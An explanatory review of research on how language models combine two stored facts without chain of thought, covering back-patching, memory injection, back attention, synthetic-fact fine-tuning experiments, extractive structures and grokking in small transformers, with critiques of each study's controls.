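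The transfer comes earlier for wrong answers than for correct ones in five models, but it was measured differently in the two sets of cases. For correct answers, blocking attention counted as a sign of transfer only if the model lost the right answer. For wrong answers, any change in the generated text counted. This looser criterion could place the transfer in earlier layers even if the network processed both sets of cases the same way.

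The averages for the bridge entity also leave out every question where Patchscopes failed to find it. In Llama 2 7B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 56% of the correct cases and 41% of the wrong ones. The mix of questions also differs, because the researchers drew up to 100 questions for each type of bridge entity in the correct set and up to 50 in the wrong set. If models identify countries in earlier layers than people, for example, a different mix alone would shift the average.

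Even a clear delay would support only half of the hypothesis. It would not show the other half, which is that later layers lack the second fact.

### Copying a later state into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues devised back-patching to test whether earlier layers could complete the failed computation. It works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record the hidden state at one position after a source layer, ℓs.
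2. Run the same prompt again, but after an earlier target layer, ℓt, replace the hidden state at that position with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and let the model write its most likely continuation.

In symbols, for position i, the second step is

h(i, ℓt) ← h(i, ℓs), where ℓt < ℓs

In the invented example, a researcher would record the hidden state at "Imagine" after layer 15, which represents Lennon, and insert it after layer 9 in the second run. Layer 10 would then receive Lennon and could add information about his spouse, which attention could carry to "is". The state passes through layers 10 to 15 twice, so the longest path to the answer grows from 32 layers to 38:

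L → L + (ℓs − ℓt)

Biran and colleagues patched "Imagine" and "is" in separate experiments. They counted a question as corrected if at least one pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. The second column below repeats how much later the bridge entity appeared in wrong cases, in layers:

| Model | Delay of the bridge | Wrong questions | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at "is" |
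|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.2 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.3 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | +3.0 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | +2.1 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.5 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | +1.3 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

The success rates range from 32% to 66%, but they do not increase with the delay. Pythia 6.9B has the highest rate at "Imagine", although its bridge entities appear earlier in wrong cases. Llama 3 8B has the longest delay and the second-lowest rate. If back-patching worked mainly by correcting lateness, we would expect higher success rates in models with longer delays, but six models of different depths are too few to settle the matter.

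The layers where patching works raise a similar problem. In Llama 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" succeeded most often when the source was one of the lower layers, but a bridge entity that the model finds late should be in a higher layer. Biran and colleagues suggest that these patches give the model a better chance at the first hop. That is different from moving the result of a completed first hop to where the second fact is stored. Patches into high target layers never worked, presumably because too few layers remained after them.

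At "is", the best patches went from upper layers to lower ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But by the upper layers, the hidden state at "is" may already contain the answer, which Patchscopes often recovered there even when the model answered wrongly. A second pass might strengthen Yoko Ono's name until it outscored the competing words, without looking up Lennon's spouse again.

Biran and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed at 100% on questions the models had already answered correctly. This does not show that back-patching is harmless, because by the same standard a question counts as correct if just one pair of layers leaves its answer right.

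### Hundreds of attempts per question

Back-patching gets many chances to succeed. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 pairs in which the target layer is below the source layer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident. At least one would then succeed for

1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 39%

of the questions. This is close to the rates for the smaller Llama models.

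The pairs are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and a patch that fails at one pair will often fail at the next. This means there are fewer than 496 separate chances. The number of pairs also doesn't explain the differences between models. Llama 2 13B has 780 pairs and the lowest success rates, while Pythia 6.9B has 496 pairs and much higher rates.

Still, accidental success is plausible. The model knows both facts, so the right answer may already be a close runner-up, and a modest disturbance could put it first. Nobody can tell how often this happens without a control, and Biran and colleagues report none that inserts random or unrelated states. A stronger test of the hypothesis would include several further experiments:

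- Insert noise or states from unrelated prompts at the same number of layer pairs, with changes as large as those that back-patching makes.
- Choose one pair of layers using some of the questions, and test it on the rest.
- Count how often some pair produces a different plausible answer, such as the spouse of another singer.
- Compare questions where the bridge entity appears late with those where it appears early. If lateness is the cause, back-patching should correct more of the late ones.

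### Controls on a related problem

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) ran two relevant controls on a different task. They gave Google's Gemma 2 9B a sentence such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", surrounded by unrelated sentences, and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. Each question had a partner with the opposite answer, and the model had to get both right. They also tested prompts that changed a country's capital or indicated a worker's gender.

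Their explanation resembles hopping too late. The network has to settle the meaning of "bank" before the question tokens read from it. Unrelated sentences delay this, so the question tokens may read the wrong meaning. In Gemma, blocking attention to the fishing rod lowered accuracy only when it was done in the first half of the layers, which suggests that information arriving later has no effect.

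Copying the state of "bank" from a later layer to an earlier one raised accuracy on all three sets of prompts. Random noise raised it only slightly, even though the researchers drew 20 noise vectors for each layer they tested and needed only one to succeed. But the noise was weak, with a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of each value in the hidden state. A back-patch probably changes the state much more, so this control does not rule out the possibility that a large disturbance alone raises accuracy.

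The other control tested whether the gains came from extra computation. Lepori and colleagues inserted the later state at every layer from the target to the source, so that no layer in between could alter it. This "frozen" version worked about as well as ordinary back-patching. They conclude that the model benefits from having the right meaning earlier, not from processing it twice. But ordinary back-patching did better when the target was one of the earliest layers, so extra processing can help there.

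Freezing would test something different on a two-hop question, because the network has to retrieve Lennon's spouse from its weights, whereas the prompt supplies the meaning of "bank". Freezing the state at "Imagine" would stop the MLPs at that position from retrieving her name in the frozen layers. Any improvement would have to come from the "is" position reading Lennon's name earlier and completing the second hop at that position.

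Freezing the state at "is", the last position, would not change the first word of the answer. After the frozen layers, that position would hold the same state as in the original run, and earlier positions cannot read from it. Any correction from back-patching at "is" must therefore come from processing the state again. Back-patching had the higher success rate at this position in all four Llama models.

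### What else a second pass could repair

Repeating layers can help models on tasks that have no obvious late bridge entity. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026), looping a block of middle layers improved two Gemma models' scores on most of the reasoning benchmarks tested, without further training. Some back-patching successes may likewise reflect a general benefit from more computation.

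A second pass might also help the model give the answer instead of the bridge entity. Yu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model gave the right answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it applied the second relation to the source, as if asked for Mozart's own spouse.

They trace the wrong answers to information that the last token reads from "mother" around layer 28. By then, the state at "mother" strongly favours the name Maria, because the model would use the same state to complete "Mozart's mother is". The information arrives too late for the model to use the features of Maria stored in layers 7 to 20, but it still activates knowledge about her spouse in layers 28 to 31. This raises the score of Leopold, the right answer, but raises Maria's even more.

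Yu and colleagues say this partly agrees with the "hopping too late" explanation. The bridge entity arrives after layers that could have helped. But the last layers still hold some of the second fact, so the model fails because the bridge entity outscores the answer. Back-patching could correct such a case by raising the score of the answer, Leopold, or lowering the score of the bridge entity, Maria.

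Another possibility is that the bridge entity has the wrong format. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates that training on single facts teaches a model to represent Lennon in one form when his name is the output and in another when it looks up a fact about him. The output form might then be unsuitable for the second hop, even if it appears early. Another pass through the lower layers might convert it to the other form.

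*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises the work of Biran, Yu and their colleagues more cautiously. It says that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has retrieved correctly. Late retrieval, competition or an unsuitable format could each cause this.

### Choosing the layers in advance

Back-patching gives the right answer only for some pairs of layers, so Biran and colleagues do not present it as a practical way to answer questions. They say it could become one if someone found an efficient way to choose the layers beforehand. For anyone who only wants better answers, they expect chain of thought to be far more effective.

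Using the same pair of layers for every question would also make the test more convincing, because each question would get one attempt instead of hundreds. In Racing Thoughts, many fixed pairs of layers brought modest gains on the ambiguous words, but none matched the improvement of more than 30% from searching separately for each pair of questions. Lepori and colleagues think that different questions may need different layers. But a search also has more chances to succeed by accident, so the gap does not prove this.

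Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a more consistent pattern when they used patching to repair answers to multi-hop questions in Vicuna 13B. For most source layers, patching into layers 6 to 16 worked best, and patches usually did better when the target layer was the same as the source layer or earlier. They suggest that after those layers the model has already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position. Only 46 of their 1,104 questions involved two facts that the model knew separately.

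Researchers have tested fixed layers on models that take images as well as text. These models also face a two-hop problem when they have to recognise a glacier in a photograph and then recall its country. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 such models with the text models they came from, or with text-only versions of the same questions. Eleven were less accurate when the entity appeared in an image, even though the comparison included only images that the model identified correctly.

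They then looked more closely at three models from the LLaVA family, which had lost much of their accuracy. In these models, a classifier could not identify the pictured object well until the middle-to-late layers. In two models that had lost little or no accuracy, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it succeeded early. This links late identification to failure more directly than the small differences Biran and colleagues found, though the models also differ in their training.

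For each LLaVA model, the researchers took 100 questions that it got wrong and its text model got right. They tried three repairs, and these are the average shares of the accuracy gap that each recovered:

| Repair | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Back-patch the image tokens over a fixed range of layers | 13% |
| Insert the text model's early MLP outputs at a random position | 16% |
| Insert the same outputs at a position chosen to favour the text model's answer | 35% |

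In the two smaller models, the back-patches copied states from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. The low rate suggests that moving late states to early layers does little without a search for the best pair of layers. The 35% supports the idea that these models are missing facts that early MLPs normally supply. But this repair has an advantage over the other two, because the method that chose the position used the text model's answer as its target.

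In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used the best-performing source and target layers instead of counting a success at any pair of layers. Back-patching image tokens raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points across five tasks and three models. On factual recall, the task closest to a two-hop question, the gains were only 0.3, 1.8 and 2.4 points. To check whether the extra computation alone could explain the gains, they also back-patched the text versions of the tasks, where the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports the idea that image information is generally processed too late, but the small gains on factual recall leave most of the problem on that task unexplained.

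Lateness may not affect all image models, either. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) copied the image states of Qwen2-VL 2B from layers 2–4 into layers 25–27, and the output hardly changed. The states may have been ready from the start, or the image information may have already reached the text tokens by layer 25, so that changing the image states there no longer mattered.

Methods that repeat layers in text models choose those layers in different ways. *Inner Loop Inference* chose a block of layers using one benchmark, WinoGrande, and kept it for the others. In Gemma 2 2B, the block was layers 10 to 13. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searches for a separate sequence of skipped and repeated layers for each input. Reusing one block avoids a search for every question, but it processes all positions again and does not isolate a late bridge entity.

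### Supplying the bridge entity

Memory injection adds the bridge entity directly to the computation. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Memory Injections*, before back-patching existed. They suspected that models often fail to recall the bridge entity at all. One of their prompts is "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", and the missing "memory" is the Great Barrier Reef.

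To inject it, they added up the vectors that the model's output matrix assigns to the tokens in "The Great Barrier Reef". They then added the sum, b, to the output of one attention sublayer:

a′ = a + τ · b

where τ sets the strength. In GPT-2 Small, this raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. The researchers tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15 and reported the best combination for each model and set of prompts:

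| Model | Prompts | Best layer | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 106 written by hand | 7 | 45% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1,000 generated | 6 | 424% |
| GPT-2 Large | 106 written by hand | 14 | 68% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,000 generated | 8 | 204% |

These are relative increases in probability, not in accuracy. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of 0.086%. A 424% increase would raise that to only about 0.45%, which would rarely make the right answer the top one.

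Injecting random common words at the same layer and strength usually lowered the probability of the answer, but it improved GPT-2 Large's results on the generated prompts by 3.5% to 17.6%. The right bridge entity did much better than random words in every case, so its meaning matters. But "Great Barrier Reef" could also raise "Australia" through simple association. A stricter control would inject the name of a reef in another country and check whether that country became the answer.

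Memory injection cannot show whether the bridge entity was late, weak or absent, because supplying it would help in all three cases. It also requires knowing the bridge entity beforehand, whereas back-patching uses only states the model itself has produced.

### Training a route back to the lower layers

Yu and colleagues built a repair that learns which later states to use. Their method, back attention, runs the prompt once and saves the hidden states. A new attention component then lets each position in a lower layer read from the saved states of higher layers, at its own position or earlier ones:

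B = softmax((h_low · Wq)(h_high · Wk)ᵀ / √d) · (h_high · Wv) · Wo

Here h_low is the lower layer's states, h_high is the saved states, and d is the size of the vectors that the component compares. The four W matrices are learned in training. The model adds B to the lower layer's states and reruns the layers from there. Unlike back-patching, this adds to the existing state instead of replacing it, and it can move information about Maria Anna Mozart from the word "mother" to the last token.

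The researchers first tried the method on small transformers trained to add two or three numbers. A one-layer network reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer network 92.5%, and a one-layer network with back attention 93.8%. They then tested different layers of a Llama 7B model on arithmetic and found that layer 6 worked best. For the main experiments, they trained back attention at that layer in four larger or newer models. Its accuracy on the two-hop questions of Biran and colleagues was:

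| Model | Before | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |

These gains don't depend on finding a pair of layers that happens to work for each question. In the Mozart example, the trained component let the last token at layer 6 read the states of "mother" from layers 27 to 30, which is the kind of route the model would need if it found the bridge too late.

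But this compares a trained component with an untrained baseline. Training on two-hop questions could also teach the model which kinds of answer to expect, or to stop answering with the bridge entity. Accuracy also rose on the other four datasets, including from 21.1% to 88.9% on an arithmetic benchmark in Llama 3 8B. To credit the two-hop gains to the late states, researchers would have to show that a trained component of the same size helps much less when it reads only from layer 6 or below.

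## Synthetic facts and the two-hop curse

It is hard to tell why a model gets a two-hop question about real facts right or wrong, because nobody knows exactly what it read about them in training. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans therefore invented facts and trained models on them. They published the work in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse* and revised it in 2025 as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The revision reports one experiment whose outcome differed from the others, and it draws a much narrower conclusion than the 2024 version.

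### Two invented facts, learned apart

In their first experiment, Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of three entities. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity and Showing is the answer. No text written before the experiment could link Russ to Showing.

The researchers taught the facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. Each fact appeared in 30 different phrasings, and the two facts of a chain never appeared in the same document. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without chain of thought, to show the models what kind of answer to give. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 chains, for which the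 training data included only the single facts.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and answered the two-hop questions well with chain of thought. Without it, they scored at chance, even though each test prompt contained 20 solved examples and the open models could choose only among the answers in the test set.

A model might compose facts too weakly to put the right answer first. To check for this, Balesni and colleagues compared the right answer's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, with the loss for answers shuffled between questions:

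advantage = average loss on shuffled answers − average loss on right answers

If the model had raised the probability of Showing even slightly, the advantage would tend to be positive, but in Llama 3 8B it was about zero. Latent accuracy was at chance with every training mixture, though Llama did worse at answering with chain of thought when the chain-of-thought examples were removed.

Balesni and colleagues called this failure the two-hop curse. The same models could answer once they wrote out the bridge entity, so neither missing knowledge nor misunderstanding the question explains it well.

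### Facts in the right order

The model may fail because it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues argue that this alone cannot explain chance-level accuracy. If the model stored each fact in a random layer, the first fact would come before the second for about half the questions, and the model should be able to answer those.

To put numbers on this, suppose that a model stores each fact in one of m layers, chosen independently and with equal probability. The chance that the first fact is in an earlier layer than the second is

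P = (m − 1) ÷ 2m

If facts can be stored in any of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, the chance P that the first fact sits in an earlier layer than the second is about 48%. If fine-tuning changed only four layers, P would still be 37.5%. Storing each fact in two places improves the odds, because order then prevents an answer only when both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first. Ignoring ties, this happens in one case in six, which leaves 83% of questions answerable. Balesni and colleagues therefore treat 50% as a lower bound.

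The argument can also test whether "hopping too late" explains failures on real facts. If lateness were the only obstacle and models stored facts in roughly random layers, they should correctly answer about half of the two-hop questions whose two facts they can recall. Yet in SOCRATES, GPT-4o correctly answered only 5.7% of such questions when the bridge entity was a year. Either something else also goes wrong, or models consistently retrieve the year in later layers than those that store facts about it.

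In their second experiment, Balesni and colleagues directly controlled the order of the facts across layers. They trained Llama 3 8B on first-hop facts while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on second-hop facts while updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on two-hop questions while updating all layers. They ran this sequence twice so that the model would not forget the earlier stages. Two-hop accuracy without chain of thought did not improve.

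### Rewarding the bridge entity

The second experiment had another part. Ordinary training rewards the model for the right answer, however it gets there. Balesni and colleagues added a reward for having the bridge entity in a hidden state, which they expected to encourage two-hop reasoning over memorised answers. The total loss was

L = L(text) + c · L(bridge)

where L(text) is the usual loss for predicting words and c sets the weight of the extra term. They applied this term at the last token of the bridge entity's description, after block 10 of the 32, which they had chosen by trying several. They tested two forms of it:

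- In the logit-lens version, the loss was low if the logit lens gave the bridge entity's token a high probability.
- In the embedding version, the loss was low if the hidden state pointed in the same direction as the vector that represents the bridge entity when it appears in a prompt.

Neither version raised two-hop accuracy. The extra loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. The model had learned to produce the right bridge entities for the training questions without learning a general way to find them.

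Because the bridge entity did not appear reliably on the test questions, the researchers could not tell whether the model would have used it. Balesni and colleagues also note that the extra term rewards the presence of the bridge entity, not its use in a second lookup. A better objective would require the bridge entity to affect the answer, but they considered this hard to implement in a large model.

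### Facts in one document or one prompt

The third experiment put the two facts closer together, in consecutive sentences of the same training document. Llama 3 8B then answered two-hop questions above chance without chain of thought. It also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt.

A model trained on both facts in the same document can learn a shortcut. Suppose a document states that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. Both names come before "Showing", so training the model to predict that word can link it to Russ as well as to Hay. The direct link to Russ is then enough to answer the two-hop question, which mentions him. The 2024 version acknowledges that models can learn such links, but its conclusion still describes the result as latent two-hop reasoning.

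Further tests with Llama fit the direct-link explanation well. When the researchers separated the two facts with irrelevant details about the same people, such as their height and love of climbing, accuracy stayed about the same. When they inserted facts about three other couples instead, accuracy fell but was still above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy was at chance, though the loss remained slightly lower than for shuffled answers. Other couples matter more for a direct link because every extra name is another candidate to associate with Showing. A model that stored the two facts separately and combined them later should be less sensitive to the other couples, provided it still learned each fact.

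Combining two facts from the prompt does not involve stored facts, and even this ability depends on the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave newly pretrained models three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required following one of those links. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored only about 50%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Llama 3 8B had much more training and was also fine-tuned on the question format, so its success is compatible with this result.

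### One invented fact and one real one

In the fourth experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact, which linked an invented entity to a real one. They then asked about something the model already knew about the real entity, such as the year of a discovery or completion. The invented entity had never appeared in the same text as the answer, so the model could not have memorised the link between them.

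Across 17 datasets of this kind, models answered only about 20% of the questions correctly on average without chain of thought. The rate varied widely with the types of bridge entity and answer. Because the researchers controlled the invented half of each chain, these correct answers are better evidence of composition than a correct answer about the Imagine prompt.

The fourth experiment differed from the first in its training as well as in its use of a real fact. In the first three experiments, Llama was trained on the data for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas the fourth used 20 passes at a rate about 13 times lower. To attribute the improvement entirely to the real fact, the researchers would need to test two invented facts with the fourth experiment's training.

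### What the revision withdrew

The 2024 version described a complete failure to compose separately learned facts and suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current models. It compared the failure with the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". It also argued that this limitation could help AI safety, because models that cannot combine facts internally should have to write down any complicated plan, where people can read it.

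The revision keeps the result for two invented facts but no longer treats it as a general limit. It says that models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning", though how this ability changes with model size remains unclear. It also warns that tests on real facts can make models look too capable because of shortcuts, while tests on invented facts can make them look incapable because the training is so unlike that of a normal model.

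Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models on real-world questions from Biran and colleagues, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts. Without chain of thought, many of the models scored zero in most question categories. More recent models do much better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt reports that GPT-4 answered only 9.7% of his two-hop questions correctly, far fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. He did not teach the models any new facts, so his results don't show whether a newer model could combine two invented facts.

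### The bridge entity as output and input

In the 2024 version, Balesni and colleagues proposed that the bridge entity has the wrong form for the second hop. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce a hidden state that makes "Hay" the most likely next word. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to the hidden states that develop from the vector for the input word "Hay". Training on single facts doesn't require these two representations of Hay to match.

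The first hop of a two-hop question produces a representation of Hay, the bridge entity, that is suited to outputting the name. The second hop needs a representation that can be used to look up facts about Hay. If the layers that store Hay's birthplace can't use the first representation, the model can fail even though it has learned both facts. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes out Hay's name, which then becomes input for the second hop.

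This would explain why putting the facts in the right layers did not help, but it does not explain why real bridge entities are easier. In a discussion of the work, the researchers said they had no good explanation for this. One idea they offered was that a bridge entity may have to appear in many facts, both as the subject and as the answer, before a model represents it in a way that serves both hops.

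Some support comes from small networks trained from scratch. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) passed the bridge entity to a second round of computation as an ordinary word vector. Two of their three designs, when trained only on the answers, answered questions about unfamiliar bridge entities almost perfectly.

Nobody has shown the mismatch directly in Balesni and colleagues' models. The embedding version of their extra reward was meant to give the bridge entity its input form, but it didn't work on the test questions, so it couldn't test the idea. A patching experiment could, by taking the hidden state that develops when the model reads "Hay" and inserting it where the two-hop question describes Russ's spouse. If the model then answered "Showing", and the inserted state did not already contain that answer, this would show that the second hop works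 when it has a suitable representation.

### Fine-tuning and the number of facts per entity

Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, from vast and varied text, but in these experiments they learned a few hundred chains in fine-tuning afterward. Balesni and colleagues reply that their 30 phrasings gave the models real knowledge of the facts, since the models could use those facts when reasoning in writing. They also point out that the reversal curse affects facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

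This reply shows that the two kinds of training can share a weakness, but it doesn't show that they share this one. The fourth experiment suggests that real facts are easier to combine. The names may also have made the task harder. The researchers used short names to keep each bridge entity to a single token, and their examples include people called View and Just and cities called Active and Nobody. A model already associates these words with other meanings, which might make it harder to learn them as names of new entities from a handful of sentences.

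The other main objection is that the first experiment included too few facts about each bridge entity. Each belonged to only two single facts and one two-hop question, whereas Lennon appears in many statements, as a performer, a husband and a subject in his own right. The researchers acknowledge that their training data may have done too little to favour composing facts over memorising answers, but say it is unclear whether ordinary pretraining text does enough either. In experiments that train networks from scratch, the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts affects whether a network learns to combine the facts.

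*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can use for further inferences in a given task, from inert facts, which it can only recall. Its experiments tested whether models that had learned invented associations, such as one between Paris and a crab, would extend them to other cities using facts they already knew. How well a simple linear readout could recover those facts from the model before fine-tuning predicted this better than whether the model could recall them. These inferences were statistical guesses, not two-hop answers, but a similar difference between facts could help explain why results varied so much across the 17 datasets.

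### When a new fact yields its consequences

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, also combined one invented fact with one real one, but they tried the invented fact in both the first and second positions. In one dataset, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and was tested on whether it would say that people in his city speak Japanese. In the other, it learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. Balesni and colleagues had not tried an invented second fact.

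Feng and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo 7B, which has 32 layers. They measured the rank of the right answer among a fixed set of options, where 0 means it came first. This measure is more lenient than accuracy because the right answer can move up without coming first. They also report that composition occurred only at certain learning rates, and they used the rates at which it was most reliable. This is another reason for caution about the two-hop curse, since a model that fails to compose facts at one learning rate may succeed at another.

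They describe the result in terms of extractive structures, three groups of components that work together when the model uses a new fact:

- Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights.
- Upstream components process the prompt so that it activates the stored fact.
- Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer, for example Tokyo into Japanese.

A component here is an MLP or an attention head at one layer and position. To find the informative ones, Feng and colleagues considered what would happen if a single component C received its fine-tuned weights while the rest of the model kept its old ones:

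I(C) = R(new weights in C only) − R(old weights everywhere)

Here R measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, for example through its log-probability. A downstream component keeps its old weights but raises R when it receives the input that the fine-tuned earlier layers would produce. An upstream component is one whose output matters more once later layers have their fine-tuned weights. The researchers estimated all three scores with a linear approximation to save computation.

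When the invented fact was the first hop, the informative components were mostly MLPs in the early and middle layers at the name "John Doe", and the downstream components were in late layers at the last token. When it was the second hop, the informative components were mainly late MLPs at the last token, and components at the source entity supplied the bridge. This agrees with the order Biran and colleagues reported, although some late attention heads also stored part of the new facts.

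Feng and colleagues then froze some of the layers during fine-tuning, so that only the rest could learn the new fact. The table gives the average rank of the right two-hop answer, where lower is better:

| Frozen layers | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no learning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Except when all layers were frozen, the model recalled the new fact itself perfectly, so it could store the fact in either part of the network. But a fact learned only in the last eight layers was of little use as a first hop, presumably because too few layers remained for the second, and one learned only in the first 24 was of little use as a second hop. This is some of the best evidence for staged composition, because the researchers controlled where the model learned the fact, and the effect reversed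 when they switched which hop used it. Memorisation can't easily explain the result, because the model had never seen John Doe linked to Japanese.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* found a similar division in how models recall single facts. It copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original and found two ways the model could retrieve a new fact about, for example, the actor Zendaya. The model could add the information while processing her name, or recall it at the last token, just before answering. Sometimes either was enough on its own, and sometimes the model needed both.

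The freezing results also raise a doubt about Balesni and colleagues' second experiment, which placed second-hop facts in layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. Those layers come after the ones holding the first-hop facts, but most of them are in the range where Feng and colleagues found that a new fact did not work as a second hop. The two studies' models both have 32 layers but may use them differently. Still, the experiment may have put the facts in the right order but placed the second-hop facts too early. Repeating it with second-hop facts in the last eight layers would test this.

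Feng and colleagues suggest that models develop extractive structures when they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already learned. If a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the sentence "People in John Doe's city speak Japanese", it can learn to retrieve Tokyo and use it to predict Japanese. If it is trained on the consequence first, it has no stored fact to retrieve and can only memorise the sentence.

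To test this, they assigned a random animal to each city, such as a tiger to Tokyo, and made up two relations, dax and wug. "John Doe dax Tokyo" was a fact, and "John Doe wug the tiger" was its consequence. They trained models on both kinds of sentence in different orders, then taught them dax facts about new people and tested them on the wug consequences. Models that had seen the facts first, or both kinds mixed together, did much better than models that had seen the consequences first, although all had learned the training sentences. The effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. The explanation does not account for why the consequences-first models still generalised a little.

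A second test moved the learned ability from one model to another. Feng and colleagues recorded how the weights changed while a model learned the consequences after the facts. They added this change to a copy of the model that had learned different facts about the same people:

W(graft) = W(different facts) + [W(facts, then consequences) − W(facts)]

As a control, they added the change from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts. The table shows the average rank of the right answer:

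| Model | Consequences of the different facts | Consequences of the original facts |
|---|---|---|
| Different facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With the control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 |

After the graft, the model gave consequences that it had never seen and that matched its own facts, so the graft had carried over a way of using facts. The rank of 3.30 suggests that the graft also carried over some memorised answers. The control carried over almost nothing but memorised answers.

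These experiments suggest a way to reconcile the two-hop curse with successful composition. No training sentence explicitly linked Tokyo to the tiger. The models had to learn that link while producing an answer about John Doe, so they could learn it from their internal representation of Tokyo. Under Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis, training on single facts doesn't provide this experience. Every city in Feng and colleagues' test had also served as a bridge entity during training, whereas Hay and the other bridge entities in the curse experiment had not. Tokyo, unlike Hay, was also already familiar to the models. Teaching a model two separate invented facts about a real city would show whether unfamiliar bridge entities cause the curse.

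## What training must supply before two facts combine

Experiments on finished models such as Llama 3 don't show what the models' training data contained about a bridge entity. Some researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on facts about an invented world, so that they know every training example and control which facts appear in combination.

### Late generalisation

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses a made-up world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations that lead to random other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation is one token, so a two-hop question has three tokens (source, first relation, second relation), and the network must predict the answer as the fourth.

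The training data contained all 40,000 single facts, but the two-hop examples could use only 38,000 (95%) of them. These 38,000 are the combined facts. The other 2,000, which appeared only on their own, are the isolated facts. Papers in this field call questions built from combined facts in-distribution and questions built from isolated facts out-of-distribution.

An eight-layer network trained on 7.2 two-hop examples per combined fact fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its accuracy on new two-hop questions about combined facts had not exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and this accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps as fitting the data had taken. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. Accuracy on questions built from isolated facts stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

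The delay between fitting the training data and answering new questions depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. With 18 examples per fact, the network answered 96.7% of the new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities and facts at the same ratio had no comparable effect. Larger networks needed fewer training steps but showed the same pattern.

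Wang and colleagues then traced the computation with the logit lens and activation patching, and found that the fully trained network composes the two facts in stages. The lower layers combine the source with the first relation, so that by layer 5 the hidden state at the first relation's token represents the bridge entity. The layers above layer 5 combine the bridge entity with the second relation and produce the answer at the last token.

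When the network had just fitted its training data, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity clearly at layer 5, but replacing that hidden state hardly affected the answer. The effect grew later, as the network learned to answer new questions. So a network that mostly recalls memorised answers can contain a clearly readable bridge entity.

To explain why the network changes its method at all, Wang and colleagues count the items that each method has to store:

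memorising: 40,000 single facts + 273,600 two-hop answers = 313,600

composing: 40,000 single facts + at most 38,000 second copies = 78,000

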